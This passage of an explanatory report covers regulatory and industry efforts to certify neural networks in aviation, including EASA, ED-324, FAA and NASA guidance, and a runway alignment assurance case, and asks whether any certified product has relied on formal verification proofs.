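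On 3 June 2026, EASA also published a proposed third issue of the concept paper for ten weeks of consultation. The draft adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also covers advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. When no person is there to catch mistakes, the safety argument depends more on the component and its backups, so formal evidence could become more valuable.

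### The draft industry standard

The European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. EUROCAE numbers it ED-324, and the SAE number appears as both ARP6983 and AS6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until the middle of that September. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE has also listed 31 December 2026 as a target. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still called it "forthcoming".

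Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft as preliminary and say the first release will cover only levels C and D. The committee has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

The draft adds a lifecycle for data, training and model verification above the existing software and hardware standards. Developers must show that the trained network keeps its performance when they turn it into a program. They cannot show this by examining software and hardware items separately, so they must assess the network after integration. A proof about the original network file could support model verification, but it would not complete the assessment after integration.

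The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network. It has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

- precision, meaning how closely outputs match the expected ones
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
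- expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data over the valid inputs

Local robustness proofs are well suited to assessing sensitivity, and output-range bounds can help assess behaviour. Expected error and statistical confidence depend on how often different inputs occur, so an ordinary proof over an input region cannot establish them. Formal evidence suits the FAA's preference for evaluating the finished product, because a verifier analyses the trained weights regardless of how the developers obtained them.

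### An international standard for robustness proofs

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is a general standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is not specific to aviation. It covers four kinds of question about a bounded set of inputs:

- stability: whether the decision or output stays the same, or close enough to the same
- sensitivity: how much the output varies
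- relevance: which inputs influence the decision
- reachability: which outputs or states the system can enter

Local robustness proofs address stability, and De Palma and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel method addresses relevance. The user chooses the set of inputs, so the safety argument must still justify that choice. A draft third part of the standard covers statistical methods.

### NASA's recommendations on evidence

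*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) goes into more detail about what formal results can contribute. The NASA report is meant to help the FAA and standards committees, and focuses on networks that developers train on labelled data and then leave unchanged.

Some of the formal evidence comes before the network exists. Engineers can write requirements in a structured form of English with a mathematical meaning and check that they are realisable, which means that an acceptable output exists for every possible input. This is stronger than consistency, which needs only some inputs for which all the requirements can hold. Suppose that a collision avoidance network has two requirements:

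1. Order a turn whenever an intruder is within 5,000 feet.
2. Never order a turn when loss of vertical separation is more than 60 seconds away.

The two requirements are consistent, because a network can satisfy both in many encounters, but they are not realisable, because no output satisfies both when an intruder is 4,000 feet away and loss of vertical separation is 80 seconds away. Finding this conflict before training takes much less work than working it out later from a verifier's counterexamples.

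Agogino and colleagues count local robustness proofs as evidence about a trained network, but developers have to define how large the input changes can be and where in the input space robustness is required. A verifier can also combine many local checks to support a claim about a larger part of the input space.

Another technique addresses the problem that requirements are written in words but the network's input is pixels. Researchers look for patterns in the network's internal activity that correspond to a feature in a requirement, such as the presence of a runway centreline. They replace the feature in the requirement with the pattern, and a verifier checks whether the required output follows. The proof is about the pattern, so it supports the original requirement only if the pattern appears whenever the feature does.

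Model counting gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. One version translates the network into a C program, turns the program into a logical formula and counts the inputs that violate a property. For example, a network with two 8-bit inputs has 65,536 possible input combinations. If 66 of them violate the property and all combinations are equally likely, the probability of a violation is about 0.1 percent. If those 66 are common in operation, the true probability could be much higher, even if the count is exact.

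When a closed-loop calculation replaces a network with its measured error rates, Agogino and colleagues require further evidence that the data represent the intended environment and that the simplified model is faithful to the network. They also expect developers to reconfirm the network's performance after converting it into an executable program and again after integrating it into the aircraft system.

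A developer can use the report to decide which kinds of evidence to collect, but the report doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, for example whether 100 local proofs or 100,000 would be enough.

### Overarching Properties and a runway system

The FAA and NASA are considering a more flexible basis for approving unconventional software, called the Overarching Properties. A product must have three of them:

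- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored report, applies these properties to a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. Three cameras feed three separate subsystems, each with a filter for abnormal images and a neural network. The networks estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the flight management system uses the estimates to steer.

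The example network takes greyscale images of the same small size as those used by the runway controller that Katz and colleagues verified. Its creators kept it simple so they could evaluate it with the verifier Marabou, but Paul and colleagues do not prescribe a verifier or any other method. Each of the three properties has a list of premises, and the engineers choose evidence for each one. Requirements connect local properties such as robustness and accuracy to the system's safety assessment, so a robustness proof could support a premise about Correctness.

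Paul and colleagues also record what the argument depends on outside the network. Conventional standards or a separate argument must cover the image pre-processing, and developers must treat images in exactly the same way during training, qualification and operation. The data for qualifying the network must be logically independent of the data for developing it. Engineers must evaluate the network after training and again on the target platform or a suitable substitute.

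Innocuity is the hardest property to support with a proof, because nobody can trace the parts of a trained network to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead require engineers to identify the network's possible failures and mitigate each one, either in the component or further downstream. They accept that a network may give a wrong answer for a normal image it has never seen, and they make the flight management system responsible for detecting such errors. That system must announce a failure when all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

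This illustrative requirement shows why the downstream part needs its own evidence. The three estimates can agree and still be wrong if all the networks have the same weakness. The example network's squared error is about four to six times as high on night images as in the other conditions, and darkness would affect all three cameras at once. Cycle length also matters. At one cycle per second, the rate at which the training images were recorded, an aircraft rolling at 50 m/s would travel 500 metres before the announcement.

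Paul and colleagues describe their approach as a foundation that needs more work, and the document is not FAA policy. One question they leave open is how to quantify a network's failure probability as engineers do for conventional sensors.

### Whether any approved product relies on such a proof

The closest public case is a pilot advisory function from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network. It chose a level D function, since the pilot makes the final decision. The FAA handles novel cases like this through an "issue paper", in which it agrees with the applicant on how to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved an issue paper for this network.

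The verification evidence they describe consists of test results for accuracy, reliability and the function's other criteria, and they do not mention formal proof. Collins has used a verifier on a network that performs an avionics function, as Clavière reported, but a supplier's use of a proof does not show that a regulator gave credit for it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals of AI applications in Europe by the end of 2025. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that learned components, including one that classifies runway signs, can follow conventional development processes up to level C. None of these demonstrations is a certified product.

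As of December 2026, none of these regulatory and industry accounts describes a product whose certification relied on neural network verification. This is weak evidence that none exists, because companies rarely publish the evidence behind an approval.
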